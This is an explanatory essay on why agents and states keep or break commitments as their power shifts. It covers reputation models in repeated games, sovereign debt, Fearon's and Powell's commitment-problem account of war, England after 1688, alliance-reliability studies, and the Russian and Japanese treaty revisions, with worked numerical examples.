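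A reputation for keeping promises can be worth more than cheating would gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, although both would do better if neither cheated. If they know how many rounds they will play and are sure that both are selfish, they cheat throughout. But according to Wolitzky, they can cooperate until the last few rounds if each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to "tit-for-tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. A selfish player then has good reason to behave like a committed one for most of the game, so its partner can learn very little from its early cooperation about how it will behave in the last rounds.

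The paradox returns if the competitors suspect only that the chain might always share the market, because the chain gains nothing by confirming that suspicion.

### What a patient agent can secure

Even an agent patient enough to satisfy the inequality may not be trusted. If all its partners expect it to cheat, they will never trust it, so it will have no trust to lose. The "folk theorem" of game theory shows that repeated dealings between patient parties can settle almost anywhere between complete distrust and full cooperation. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) describes how a small doubt about motives narrows this range by eliminating the outcomes worst for the patient party.

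*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) considers one long-lived agent that deals with a series of partners, each of whom meets it once. The partners think there is some chance, however small, that the agent always behaves in the way it would most like to bind itself to. Levine and Fudenberg proved that in any equilibrium (any set of strategies that no party would gain by changing alone), the agent's average earnings are at least close to what it would get by actually binding itself. Any shortfall disappears as the agent's discount factor, δ, approaches 1.

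A small example game in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows why. We can think of the long-lived agent as a supplier who can take care or cut corners, while each customer places either a large or a small order.

| | Customer orders large | Customer orders small |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier takes care | Supplier 2, customer 3 | Supplier 0, customer 2 |
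| Supplier cuts corners | Supplier 3, customer 0 | Supplier 1, customer 1 |

In a single deal, the supplier earns 1 more by cutting corners than by taking care, whatever the customer orders. The customer places a large order when it thinks the supplier is more likely than not to take care. It therefore places a small order, and the supplier earns 1. If the supplier could bind itself to take care, it would earn 2.

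Suppose the customers initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the supplier is the type that always takes care, and the supplier does take care every time. A customer orders small only if they think care is at most 50% likely. When later customers see that the supplier took care on that order, the probability they give to the always-careful type at least doubles. That probability can double only nine times without exceeding 1, so the supplier can lose at most nine large orders, no matter how many customers it has.

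If δ is 0.99, the supplier averages at least 1.83 per round even when all nine small orders come at the start. If δ is 0.9, the guarantee falls to 0.77, which is less than the 1 the supplier could get by always cutting corners. So the theorem is of very little use to an agent unless it is patient.

This counting argument works only if customers can see careful work even when they don't trust the supplier. A small order lets them see it, but often a partner who doesn't trust an agent refuses to deal with it and learns nothing. Levine and Fudenberg noted that their result has to change when one side moves before the other, because an agent's different strategies may then look identical to observers. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) points out that, in a trust game, the theorem guarantees a patient agent no more than zero, the payoff it would get if nobody ever trusted it. This limitation is serious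 because, with most promises, someone has to rely on the agent before it can show that it keeps its word.

Partners may also leave for good. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that in many settings the partners' own choices affect whether the game continues. If customers could close the account during the nine lean orders, the supplier might never reach the tenth. Short memories are less of a problem than they appear, since *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) identifies a class of games in which a sufficiently patient agent can secure its commitment payoff however little of the past its partners remember.

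The result can also fail when the partner is as patient as the agent, or even somewhat less patient. Wolitzky explained that such a partner might suspect the agent of behaving well now in order to exploit it later. For example, a carmaker could fear that its foundry will take care on small orders only until the carmaker places a large one. More careful work on small orders won't dispel this fear, because a foundry with that plan would do the same work.

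### Why reputations fade when conduct is hard to see

Cripps and colleagues asked what happens if customers see only the results of the supplier's work, which depend partly on luck. Suppose 90% of castings are sound when the supplier takes care and 70% when it cuts corners. Suppose also that customers expect a supplier that isn't the always-careful type to cut corners.

If customers think a supplier is equally likely to be careful or not, one faulty casting lowers the probability they assign to its being careful from 50% to 25%. If they are already 99% sure it is careful, the same fault lowers that probability only to 97%, because they attribute the fault to bad luck. The better the supplier's reputation becomes, the less it loses from a single lapse, and eventually it gains by cutting corners now and then. If customers could see the work itself, one lapse would expose the supplier immediately.

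Each lapse does little damage to a supplier's reputation, but lapses make faults more frequent, and customers can eventually detect the increase. Cripps and colleagues proved that a supplier who isn't truly committed to taking care will almost certainly lose its reputation for care in the long run, however much it values future profits. Their proof assumes that any result can follow from any conduct, and that customers could work out the supplier's usual conduct from enough results. It applies only to reputations for behaviour that the supplier would abandon if it were making only one deal.

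A patient supplier can profit from its reputation for many years and still lose it later. This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's theorem, which concerns average earnings calculated from the start, when early rounds count the most.

A supplier that loses its reputation may still keep some customers, because the prospect of future dealings can support some trust. With the 90% and 70% figures, the formula Cripps and colleagues give for their example implies that a patient supplier whose motives everyone knows can average between 1 and 1.5 per round. That is less than the 2 it would get by binding itself, but the upper end is well above what it would earn without any trust.

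A reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing customers' doubt about what type of agent they are dealing with. Wolitzky describes a model in which the agent's type has a small chance of changing each period, as it might if a firm got new managers. Even a very small chance makes reputation valuable again in the long run, because customers can never be completely sure of the agent's current type.

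But limited records can also lead to repeated breaches. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz that Wolitzky also discusses, partners see only what the agent did in a fixed number of recent periods. After exploiting someone, the agent behaves well while trust gradually recovers. It exploits its partners again once its last offence has dropped off the visible record, so a perfectly clean record is a sign that a breach is about to happen.

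### A borrower that can save for itself

Government borrowing from abroad is a natural test of the theory, since lenders have few ways to force a government to pay. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argued in *Sovereign Debt* that, under fairly general conditions, a small country's desire to be able to borrow again in a bad year isn't enough to support lending to it. They concluded that lenders need direct sanctions, such as the power to interfere with the country's trade.

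Suppose a country has good and bad harvests in alternate years and borrows at 10% interest. In a good year, it owes $121 million and pays $31 million, leaving $90 million. By the following year, the debt has grown to $99 million. The harvest is bad, so the country borrows another $11 million and owes $110 million. A year later, when the harvest is good, it owes $121 million again.

Suppose the borrower defaults in a good year and nobody ever lends to it again. It deposits $10 million of the $31 million it owed in a foreign bank and spends the other $21 million. By the time the bad harvest comes, the deposit has grown to $11 million, the same amount it would have borrowed. If it does this in every cycle, it is no worse off in bad years and $21 million better off in good ones, so the threat to stop lending gives it no reason to repay.

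Real harvests are less predictable, so a real country would need insurance as well as savings. Bulow and Rogoff assume that, even after a default, the country can pay in advance, on fair terms, for a contract that pays out more when times are bad.

1. Lenders won't let the country's debt grow beyond what it could ever repay, so any lending plan has a point at which the debt is about as large, relative to the country's resources, as it will ever be.
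2. From that point on, the plan requires the country to pay in more than it can expect to take out.
3. The country can default at that point and put the money it was due to pay into savings and insurance. These can match everything that the plan would have given it later, with something left over.
4. It will therefore default. Lenders can foresee this, and the same reasoning applies to every plan that puts the country in debt, so lenders who rely on reputation alone won't lend.

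The country's savings and insurance have reduced v in the inequality to zero. Like the agent whose v fell from 10 to 2, the country can now provide for itself what it once needed from partners.

Kletzer and Wright (1995), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, questioned whether a defaulting country could save and insure itself on fair terms. They pointed out that Bulow and Rogoff assume the country's new financial partner will pay out later even when it would rather not. If no court can hold the country to its word, perhaps none can hold the new partner to its word either. The country would then be handing over its money on trust, as its lenders once did.

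In Kletzer and Wright's model, lending survives even though nobody can commit to anything. If the borrower defaults, it gets no further money until it accepts new terms that give the lender all the gains from their relationship. The lender has no reason to soften this punishment, because it profits from carrying it out. A rival that tries to deal with the defaulter before then can expect the other lenders to tempt the defaulter away. Kletzer and Wright compare this to medieval Maghribi traders, who were willing to cheat a known cheat. The model assumes that everyone can see everyone else's past actions; such punishments would be much harder to organise if deals were secret.

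Another reply to Bulow and Rogoff is that creditors may be able to seize a defaulter's foreign deposits. If our country had nowhere safe to put its savings, default would bring it $31 million in each good year and cost it $11 million in each bad one. It would keep paying only if a dollar was worth more than about three times as much to it in a bad year as in a good one. That might be true in a famine, but probably not in a mild recession.

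Default may also damage the country's reputation in other dealings, such as trade talks, military alliances or negotiations with foreign companies that might build factories there. The country in the example gains $21 million in every good year by defaulting, so it would keep paying if default cost it more than that in these other dealings. But some partners, such as a military ally that badly needs the alliance, may overlook the breach, as with the linked contracts in the previous section.

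## What happens to an agreement when one side grows stronger?

A country that can build its own savings and insurance has much less reason to repay its foreign lenders than one that will need to borrow again. A country that gains this ability has undergone a power shift, which is a change in what each party could get by force or by acting alone. The agreement's terms have not changed, but one side now has better alternatives.

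### What growth does to the exit cost

Two years into its contract, the foundry stood to gain $7 million by leaving and to lose $7.5 million. If it then grows to several times its size, it can hold out for a better price from the turbine maker, which raises the gain from leaving to $8 million. It can also afford to fight the carmaker's claim for years, which cuts the expected damages from $3 million to $2 million. Whether the other $4.5 million of the loss changes depends on how the foundry grew.

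| $ million | Before growing | After buying up rival foundries | After winning orders from nine more carmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from leaving | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Damages | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Future dealings | 2.5 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Disentangling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stranded value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exit cost | 7.5 | 4.0 | 13.0 |

A foundry that has bought up its rivals breaks the agreement because it no longer risks losing later business. But if it has grown by supplying nine more carmakers, it keeps the agreement, since it has far more business to lose when they hear about a breach.

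Reputation is probably the first constraint to weaken, because one good substitute for a partner can make that partner's trust unimportant. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) cites John Veitch's research on medieval rulers, who mostly protected their reputations for repaying debts but repudiated those debts when a richer source of funds appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France confiscated the Templars' wealth in similar circumstances.

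Legal penalties usually stay effective longer, since a court can still enforce them against a foundry that has outgrown its customer. No court can make a state pay, so the penalties it faces come from other states and shrink as it outgrows them. Growth affects specialised assets least, because the moulds fit only one carmaker's engines however large the foundry becomes.

Growth may also make an agent more patient. North and Weingast noted that rulers fighting for survival cared little about future loans and often repudiated their debts. A ruler strong enough to feel safe can give future dealings more weight, and so may value its reputation more. But a growing state that relies on others for oil may instead try to end that reliance. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Copeland's argument that trade reinforces peace only when states don't fear that their partners will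 cut them off.

### A promise that would be worthless next year

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a power shift can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid, even when neither has misjudged the other. Robert Powell put the argument in a form that is easy to try out with numbers in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Suppose two states share a port that brings in $100 million a year. Either can start a war, and the winner keeps the port for good, but the war permanently destroys a fifth of the revenue. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance from next year on. Both states have a discount factor of 0.95, so they value an income of $1 million a year forever, starting now, at $20 million.

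If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 70% of $80 million a year, or $56 million. A permanent 60–40 split in its favour would be better for both sides. But next year, the rising state could expect $56 million a year from a war, so it won't settle for $40 million. The declining state will then have to give it $56 million a year, leaving only $44 million for itself. The rising state can therefore credibly offer at most the port's entire revenue this year, followed by $44 million a year.

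| Value today, $ million | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1,120 | 480 |
| A 60–40 split that lasts for ever | 1,200 | 800 |
| All the revenue this year, then 44–56 | 936 | 1,064 |

The declining state attacks because $1,120 million is more than $936 million. Both states would gladly agree to keep the 60–40 split if the declining state could rely on the rising state's promise. But both know that the rising state would do better to break that promise next year.

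In this example, Powell's condition for an attack is

δ(p + Δ)(1 − d) − p(1 − d) > d.

Here p is the rising state's present chance of winning, Δ is how much that chance will rise next year, d is the fraction of the revenue that war destroys, and δ is the discount factor. The left side measures how much the rising state improves its prospects in a war by waiting a year. The right side is what the two states save by not fighting. With our numbers, the left side is 0.532 − 0.24, or 0.292, and the right side is 0.2. If both states are extremely patient, the condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, so when war destroys a fifth of the revenue, the rising state's chance of winning has to increase by more than 25 percentage points in a year to cause an attack.

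Fearon's own condition is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is what war costs the declining state, measured in years of the port's full revenue. If that cost is four years' revenue, the left side is 0.365 and the right side is only 0.01. The cost of war matters so little here because in Fearon's model the rising state makes the demands. Once it is stronger, it will demand so much that the declining state barely prefers peace, so a more costly war also leads to a worse peace.

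Fearon stressed that the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, and may do so even if it expects no invasion. Better knowledge of the other side's intentions wouldn't prevent the attack, since each side already understands what the other wants. The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year unless it got $60 million, it would not need to fight now. But a war next year would bring it only $24 million a year, so the rising state would not believe the threat.

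Fearon's main illustration is the First World War. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which might have broken up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but once it was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a more aggressive policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one. Fearon thought this made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he did not claim that it caused the war by itself.

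Powell pointed out that the same problem can lead to coups and civil wars, and can lead a party in power to put a policy beyond its successors' reach even if that makes the policy work less well. In each case, one side expects to be weaker later and can secure a share now by doing something wasteful. Similarly, a carmaker that saw its foundry buying up rivals might move its orders while there was still another foundry to use. A long contract would be cheaper for both companies, but only if a court could still enforce it against the foundry after it had grown.

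### Slow shifts and small concessions

If the rising state's chance of winning in the port example went from 30% to 70% in equal yearly steps over eight years, there would be no war. The declining state could take all the revenue for eight years and $44 million a year after that. This is worth about $1,257 million today, compared with $1,120 million from attacking, and attacking would remain worth less than peace in every later year. The rising state still ends up with $56 million a year, so the original terms disappear, as they do when the shift is fast.

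Sometimes the agreement itself causes the shift. A state that gives up land with military value will be weaker in the next negotiation and may have to give up more. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which such a state still never fights, provided that a small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The stronger side takes a little at a time and always leaves the other indifferent between fighting and giving in.

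The result changes if one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, gives its owner a sudden advantage. Powell found that when war destroys a fraction d of what the two sides are fighting over, war is certain only if the land raises its owner's chance of winning by at least d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth, the threshold is again 25 percentage points. A partner that would fight over one large demand may therefore lose almost everything without a fight by conceding many small things.

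### Why a strong party might tie its own hands

The rising state also loses out because it can't make a believable promise. An early attack leaves it with $480 million, when a lasting 60–40 split would have been worth $800 million. It may therefore do better to limit its own growth. Suppose it gives up some forts, so that its chance of winning will rise only to 50%. Next year, it will be able to claim just $40 million a year. The declining state can now take all the revenue this year and $60 million a year afterwards, which is worth $1,240 million, so it has no reason to attack. The rising state gives up half of its expected gain in strength but gets $760 million, which is $280 million more than it would have after an early attack.

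Fearon thought the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" worked this way. European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make gains too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. The method works only if the rising state can't easily take back what it has given up.

Another way for a strong party to bind itself is to help its weaker partners act together. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, used this idea to explain why medieval rulers allowed foreign merchants to form guilds. Suppose a city collects $6 in tolls on every $100 of goods and spends $5 on protecting the merchant who brings them. It can save the $5 by letting thieves rob him. If only he stays away afterwards, the city loses very little, because he brings a small share of its trade. But if all the merchants leave whenever the city fails to protect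 one of them, it loses its $1 profit on every $100 of goods in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth $9 today, more than the $5 saved.

*Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later version of the argument, tests it on the city of Bruges. In 1280, German merchants and most of the other foreign traders moved their business elsewhere over repeated abuses. After they returned, Bruges kept its agreements with the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans, whose local association couldn't control merchants back in Germany. The German towns then learned to act together, and excluded Bremen's merchants from their trading posts abroad when Bremen refused to join an embargo on Norway. When the Germans boycotted Bruges again in 1307, without the other foreign traders, the city gave in and kept its word for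 decades.

Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute part of this account, arguing that guilds needed to restrict their membership but did not need to punish members who broke an embargo. In both versions, the ruler's promise depends on the merchants being able to leave together. Merchants can also misuse this ability, as the German towns did when they later used their combined strength to crush competing traders.

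### England after 1688

The English Crown is a well-known case of a powerful borrower that became more trustworthy once it had less freedom. In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan and insisted that his lenders renew it. They didn't get their money back until 1628, when his son was king.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent. Parliament represented the kind of people who lent the money and controlled new taxes. Kings could also no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast argued that these limits made the Crown's promises credible. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% on its first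 long-term loan in 1693 and 3% on a loan in 1731.

The fall in interest rates is weaker evidence than it looks. Sussman and Yafeh, in a paper also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the extra interest lenders charged for the risk of British government debt stayed high after the revolution and rose in the following decades. If lenders had immediately believed that the new rules made them safe, that extra interest should have dropped. Rates also moved with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century.

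In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) argued more narrowly that the main change was that Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods. It gave William the customs revenue for six months, then for another six, then for a year, and later for four and five years. Cox estimated that Parliament could cut off about 7% of the Crown's annual income under James II and 69% under William and Mary. By 1700, tax receipts were three times their average for the decades before the revolution, which fits his view that Parliament was willing to grant more to a king it could control.

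In Cox's account, the king kept his promises because he would soon need more money from the people he had made them to. Parliament made sure that the Crown kept needing money, whereas the foundry that bought up its rivals had removed this kind of need.

It is less clear that the Crown chose to bind itself. North and Weingast wrote that the new institutions were "forced, often violently, upon the Crown". Parliamentary forces had already removed two kings, and North and Weingast thought the outcome would probably have been different if the Crown had controlled a standing army. William did get loans in return, which paid for his war against France. But he accepted limits that others were strong enough to impose, so his case is weak evidence that a ruler with nothing to fear would do the same.

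### Victors who hold back

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry examines voluntary restraint by the victors in the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war may be stronger relative to other states than it will ever be again. If it uses its whole advantage at once, it will have to keep forcing weaker states to obey. Ikenberry argued that it can do better by joining institutions that limit its freedom and give weaker states a say. Those states then cooperate more willingly, and the victor gets rules it likes, which may still be in place after its lead shrinks.

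John Ikenberry's strongest case is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to its allies through NATO and a set of economic institutions. He thought democracies find it easier to bind themselves this way because foreign governments can follow their debates and lobby their officials, and so can see policy changes coming.

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by the balance of power between them, doubt that such institutions restrain anyone strong enough to ignore them. On their view, the United States accepted limits after 1945 because it needed allies against the Soviet Union and gave up little in return. Ikenberry pointed out that NATO outlasted the Soviet Union, which counts against the idea that only a shared enemy held it together. But the United States may have stayed because the benefits of the alliance still outweighed the burdens. To separate the two explanations, we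 would need cases in which a strong state kept an agreement that had become a net burden.

### How fast power shifts, and who can see it coming

Monteiro and Debs say that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause a preventive war are extremely rare. If so, most agreements with a growing partner will probably end in gradual renegotiation. Faster shifts may come from new technology. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superhuman AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds.

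The port example also assumes that both states know exactly how the balance of power will change. Suppose the declining state instead expects the rising state's chance of winning to stay at 30%. It keeps $76 million this year and offers the other side $24 million, which is what the other side could expect from a war. Next year, it discovers its mistake and has to give up $56 million a year. Its share over the whole period is worth $912 million, compared with the $1,120 million it could have had by attacking before the balance shifted.

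The declining state can also make the opposite mistake. If it attacks because it fears a rise that was never going to happen, it gives up a peace worth $1,520 million for a war worth $1,120 million. Fearon acknowledged that he had not worked out how private information changes the bargaining, and left this for later research.

A state that expects to grow stronger also has a reason to hide it. If it keeps its growth secret, it gets $24 million this year and $56 million a year afterwards, worth $1,088 million in total. If it publicly gave up half of that growth, it would get only $760 million. It benefits from binding itself only if the other side would otherwise see the shift coming in time to attack.

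## Do states keep their commitments once they could break them?

Military alliances are a good test of whether states keep commitments they could break, because states write down their promises, no court can enforce them, and a war usually shows which states keep them.

### How often allies keep their word

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) studied alliance commitments made between 1816 and 1944 and found that states honoured about 75% of them when war came.

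Two statistical studies from around 1980 had put the figure at only 27% and 23%. Storm (2023) explains in *Measuring alliance reliability* that these studies asked whether states joined their allies' wars. Many treaties require only neutrality or talks. A state that promised neutrality and stayed neutral has kept its word, but this measure counts it as unreliable. Other treaties apply only to certain enemies. The United States limited its duties under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so that treaty did not oblige it to help Pakistan against India in 1971.

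Leeds reasoned that leaders have to give something up to form an alliance, so they seldom sign one they expect to break. She therefore expected most violations to come from states that lose little by breaking their word or whose circumstances have changed since they signed. She found evidence of both. Major powers and non-democracies broke their commitments more often than other states, and a change in a state's power or in how it makes policy strongly predicted violation.

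The result for major powers fits the idea that states weigh what they would gain by breaking a commitment against what they would lose, because a state that can defend itself loses less when its allies stop trusting it. The result for democracies is more disputed. IGCC's *Why democracies aren't more reliable alliance partners* argues that reliability depends on a state's geopolitical situation and its opportunities to renege rather than on its domestic institutions.

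Later estimates are lower. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that states honoured 50% of their commitments. Storm reports that its figure for promises to defend an ally under attack was 41%. The most recent estimate, from *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), is about two-thirds over two hundred years. That paper also found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for much of the drop.

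### Only some promises face a test

These percentages cover only alliances that war tested, and enemies have some choice over which alliances to test. An aggressor will prefer a victim whose allies look unlikely to join the war.

Suppose there are 100 alliances. In 80 of them the allies would certainly fight for each other, and in the other 20 there is an even chance they would. Enemies attack 5% of the firm alliances and 50% of the shaky ones.

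| | Firm alliances | Shaky alliances | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Allies that would fight if called on | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Alliances attacked | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Allies that do fight | 4 | 5 | 9 |

A researcher would see allies honour 9 of 14 commitments, or 64%, although they would have honoured 90% of them.

Storm found that, in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States has not fulfilled a single alliance commitment since 1945. Most American alliances have nonetheless lasted, and a pact that deters every attacker never enters the data. The method also counts a commitment as fulfilled only if the ally goes to war. When China shelled Taiwan's outlying islands in 1958, American warships escorted the supply convoys but did not join the fighting. Storm uses the crisis to show that a yes-or-no measure handles this kind of help poorly.

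A second problem makes states look more reliable than they are. If governments mainly promise what they already intend to do, a high rate of compliance is weak evidence that their promises restrained them. A country that would have defended its neighbour anyway can sign a treaty to do so and keep it for a century. To learn whether the treaty changed its behaviour, we would need to know what the country did when its neighbour was attacked and it would rather have stayed out.

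### What makes states leave early

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006, with a version published in 2007) avoids part of the first problem by studying how alliances end, whether or not a war tests them. It covers 304 alliances between pairs of states, formed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 105 ended when a member violated the terms or left early, and 75 ended when both members agreed to replace their main obligations with different ones. Another 47 ran their course, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The remaining 44 were either still in force at the end of 2001 or had been replaced by a new agreement with the same obligations.

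For each year of each alliance, Leeds and Savun compared the members' current situation with their situation when they signed. They then estimated how various changes affected the risk that an alliance still in force would end early by violation or renegotiation, and separately, the risk that it would end by violation alone.

| Change or feature | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| A member's share of world power has changed by more than 10% | Risk of early ending 88% higher |
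| A member's political institutions have changed | Risk of early ending 53% higher |
| The outside threat to a member has fallen by more than 30% | Risk of early ending 62% higher |
| A member has just formed another alliance | Risk of early ending 226% higher |
| Both members are democracies | Risk of violation 55% lower |
| One member is a major power and the other is not | Risk of violation 59% lower |
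| The treaty also covers non-military matters | Risk of violation 62% lower |

Suppose an alliance has a 5% chance of ending early in any year. About 40% of such alliances would end early within ten years. If the yearly chance were 88% higher, at 9.4%, about 63% would.

The effect of power held up when Leeds and Savun used thresholds from 5% to 30%, but the effect of a reduced threat was statistically reliable only at the threshold they chose. They also warned that the figure for new alliances is probably misleading, because a state that already wants to leave may look for another partner first.

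The power result supports the general idea that agreements depend on the conditions in which states signed them. It is weaker evidence that growing stronger makes a state more likely to break its commitments, because Leeds and Savun counted both gains and losses of power by either member. They expected both to matter, since a state that grows stronger needs its ally less, while a state that grows weaker is less useful to its ally and can take fewer risks on its behalf. The 88% rise combines the two, so we can't use it to determine how much growth contributes by itself.

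Leeds and Savun also found major powers more reliable than Leeds had in her earlier study, at least when they ally with weaker states. The two findings are compatible because the earlier study concerns what states do when a war triggers their alliance obligations, while the later one concerns how alliances end. Leeds and Savun's explanation was that a major power often gives protection in exchange for something else, such as support on other issues, so it may have a good reason to keep the alliance even if it has no military need for its ally.

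Treaties that also covered trade, territory or minority rights ended in violation less often, perhaps because a member that breaks one promise puts the others at risk, as with the ten linked contracts. But states may also write broader treaties with partners they already expect to keep, in which case the extra promises would reflect a strong relationship rather than create it.

Leeds and Savun found that treaties requiring formal ratification ended in violation about as often as informal agreements, though they had expected ratified treaties to be harder to break. Alliances with joint commands, bases or planning were more likely than others to end in violation. This also surprised them, since it would be expensive for these allies to build the same thing with someone else. They had no clear explanation, but suggested that some of these allies may have fallen out over the joint arrangements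 before they were fully working. Specialised investment therefore doesn't always tie states together, and it may give them more to disagree about.

### What unreliable allies pay

If breaking a promise damages a state's reputation, the state should have more trouble finding allies afterwards. Douglas Gibler tested this in *The Costs of Reneging* (2008). According to Narang and LeVeck's *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019), he found that states which had honoured their commitments were more likely to find allies later. Gibler attached the reputation to the leader in office at the time. If he was right, a state can lose part of a bad reputation by changing its government.

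Narang and LeVeck studied what kinds of alliances unreliable states still manage to join. They counted each state's past violations from a list of 71 between 1919 and 1989. Each additional violation made a state's next alliance about 4% more likely to include several members instead of one partner. They argued that several members can absorb one default more easily. States with unreliable allies also seemed to insure themselves by forming more alliances. A state had about 5% more two-member alliances on average for each additional violation by its least reliable ally, although Narang and LeVeck cautioned that a state with many allies is also more likely to have an unreliable one.

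These effects are small. Narang and LeVeck's model explained only about one percentage point more of the variation in the type of alliance states joined when it included their records of violations. States with more violations of their own also held more two-member alliances, perhaps because states that sign many agreements have more to break. This association was no longer statistically reliable when Narang and LeVeck compared each state with itself over time.

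Narang and LeVeck also found that, within most alliances, the less reliable members tended to be the more powerful ones. They compare an unreliable state to a risky bond that has to pay a higher return, because the state must offer more military strength to be worth having as an ally. For a growing state, this means that strength can make up for a bad reputation as well as reduce the need for a good one.

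A breach may not alarm a state's other allies. Iain Henry's *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* challenges the belief that abandoning one ally would damage the United States' alliances worldwide. Allies that fear being dragged into a war more than being abandoned may welcome the decision.

### What defaulters pay

The cost of breaking a promise is easier to measure in debt markets because lenders put a price on it. Bulow and Rogoff's theorem implies that wanting to borrow again isn't enough to make a government repay, but historical evidence suggests that lenders do keep track of who repaid and under what conditions.

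Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) examined about three centuries of lending to governments. Tomz found that new borrowers paid higher interest until they had built up a record. He also found that defaulting in a deep depression hurt a government's reputation less than defaulting when it could easily have paid, and that a government that kept paying through a depression surprised its lenders and improved its standing. He found little evidence that lenders relied on gunboats or trade sanctions to collect debts.

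Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch measured how the size of a government's breach affects its later borrowing in *Sovereign Defaults: The Price of Haircuts* (2013). A "haircut" is the share of their money that lenders lose when a government restructures its debts. They studied 180 restructurings between 1970 and 2010, in which lenders lost a little under 40% on average. When the haircut was 22 percentage points larger, the government paid about 1.5 percentage points more interest in the fourth and fifth years afterwards, and its chance of returning to the international bond market in any given year was about half as high.

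Suppose a government owes $50 billion and saves $11 billion by making its lenders lose an extra 22%. If it later borrows $10 billion and pays 1.5 points more for it, the extra interest is $150 million a year, or only $3 billion over twenty years. Longer exclusion from the market could cost much more. If the government would otherwise have had a 20% chance of returning each year, it can now expect to wait ten years instead of five, and it may need the money badly in the meantime.

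Governments that impose large losses on their lenders are often in worse economic trouble than others, so lenders may charge them more for that reason too. Cruces and Trebesch tried to control for this, but nobody can assign losses at random. Their results are best read as showing that lenders don't simply disregard past losses.

### Four ways out of a treaty

Averages over hundreds of agreements don't show how states get out of them. In four well-known cases, one party, sometimes the weaker and sometimes the stronger, got out in a different way each time, and the consequences varied with who was still able to object.

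After Russia lost the Crimean War, the Treaty of Paris of 1856 barred it from keeping a war fleet or naval arsenals on the Black Sea. Russia accepted this for fourteen years. At the end of October 1870, days after a large French army had surrendered to the Prussians at Metz, the Russian government announced that it no longer considered itself bound by these terms. France had been one of the main powers behind the treaty and was in no position to enforce it. Prussia was sympathetic to Russia, and Britain was unwilling to fight without allies.

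Britain did object to how Russia had gone about it. The powers met in London in January 1871 and declared that no state could release itself from a treaty without the consent of the others. Russia signed the declaration, conceding that it should have sought their consent first. Two months later, the same powers agreed to abolish the Black Sea clauses, which gave Russia everything it had claimed.

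Russia could break part of the treaty mainly because the coalition that enforced it had fallen apart, rather than because Russia itself had grown stronger. It still attended the conference and said that it would respect the rest of the treaty, because it had to keep dealing with the other signatories and a new agreement was more useful to it than a disputed claim.

Japan took much longer to get out of its treaties, but did so without breaking them. The treaties it signed with Western powers from 1858 onwards let foreigners in Japan answer to their own consuls instead of Japanese courts, and soon also kept its import duties very low. Japan sought to revise them from the early 1870s. Western governments replied that they could not leave their citizens to a legal system they didn't trust, so Japan adopted a constitution and rewrote its laws on largely European lines. In July 1894, Britain agreed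 to give up its consular courts from 1899, and the other powers followed. Japan regained full control over its tariffs in 1911.

Britain signed the revised treaty about two weeks before Japan declared war on China, so Japan's victories in that war don't explain why Britain agreed. Japan was already growing stronger, and its partners could see that the old terms would not last. Japan also gave foreign merchants the right to live and trade outside the treaty ports. It had to wait about four decades for new terms, but renegotiating left its reputation intact, and by 1902 it had an alliance with Britain.

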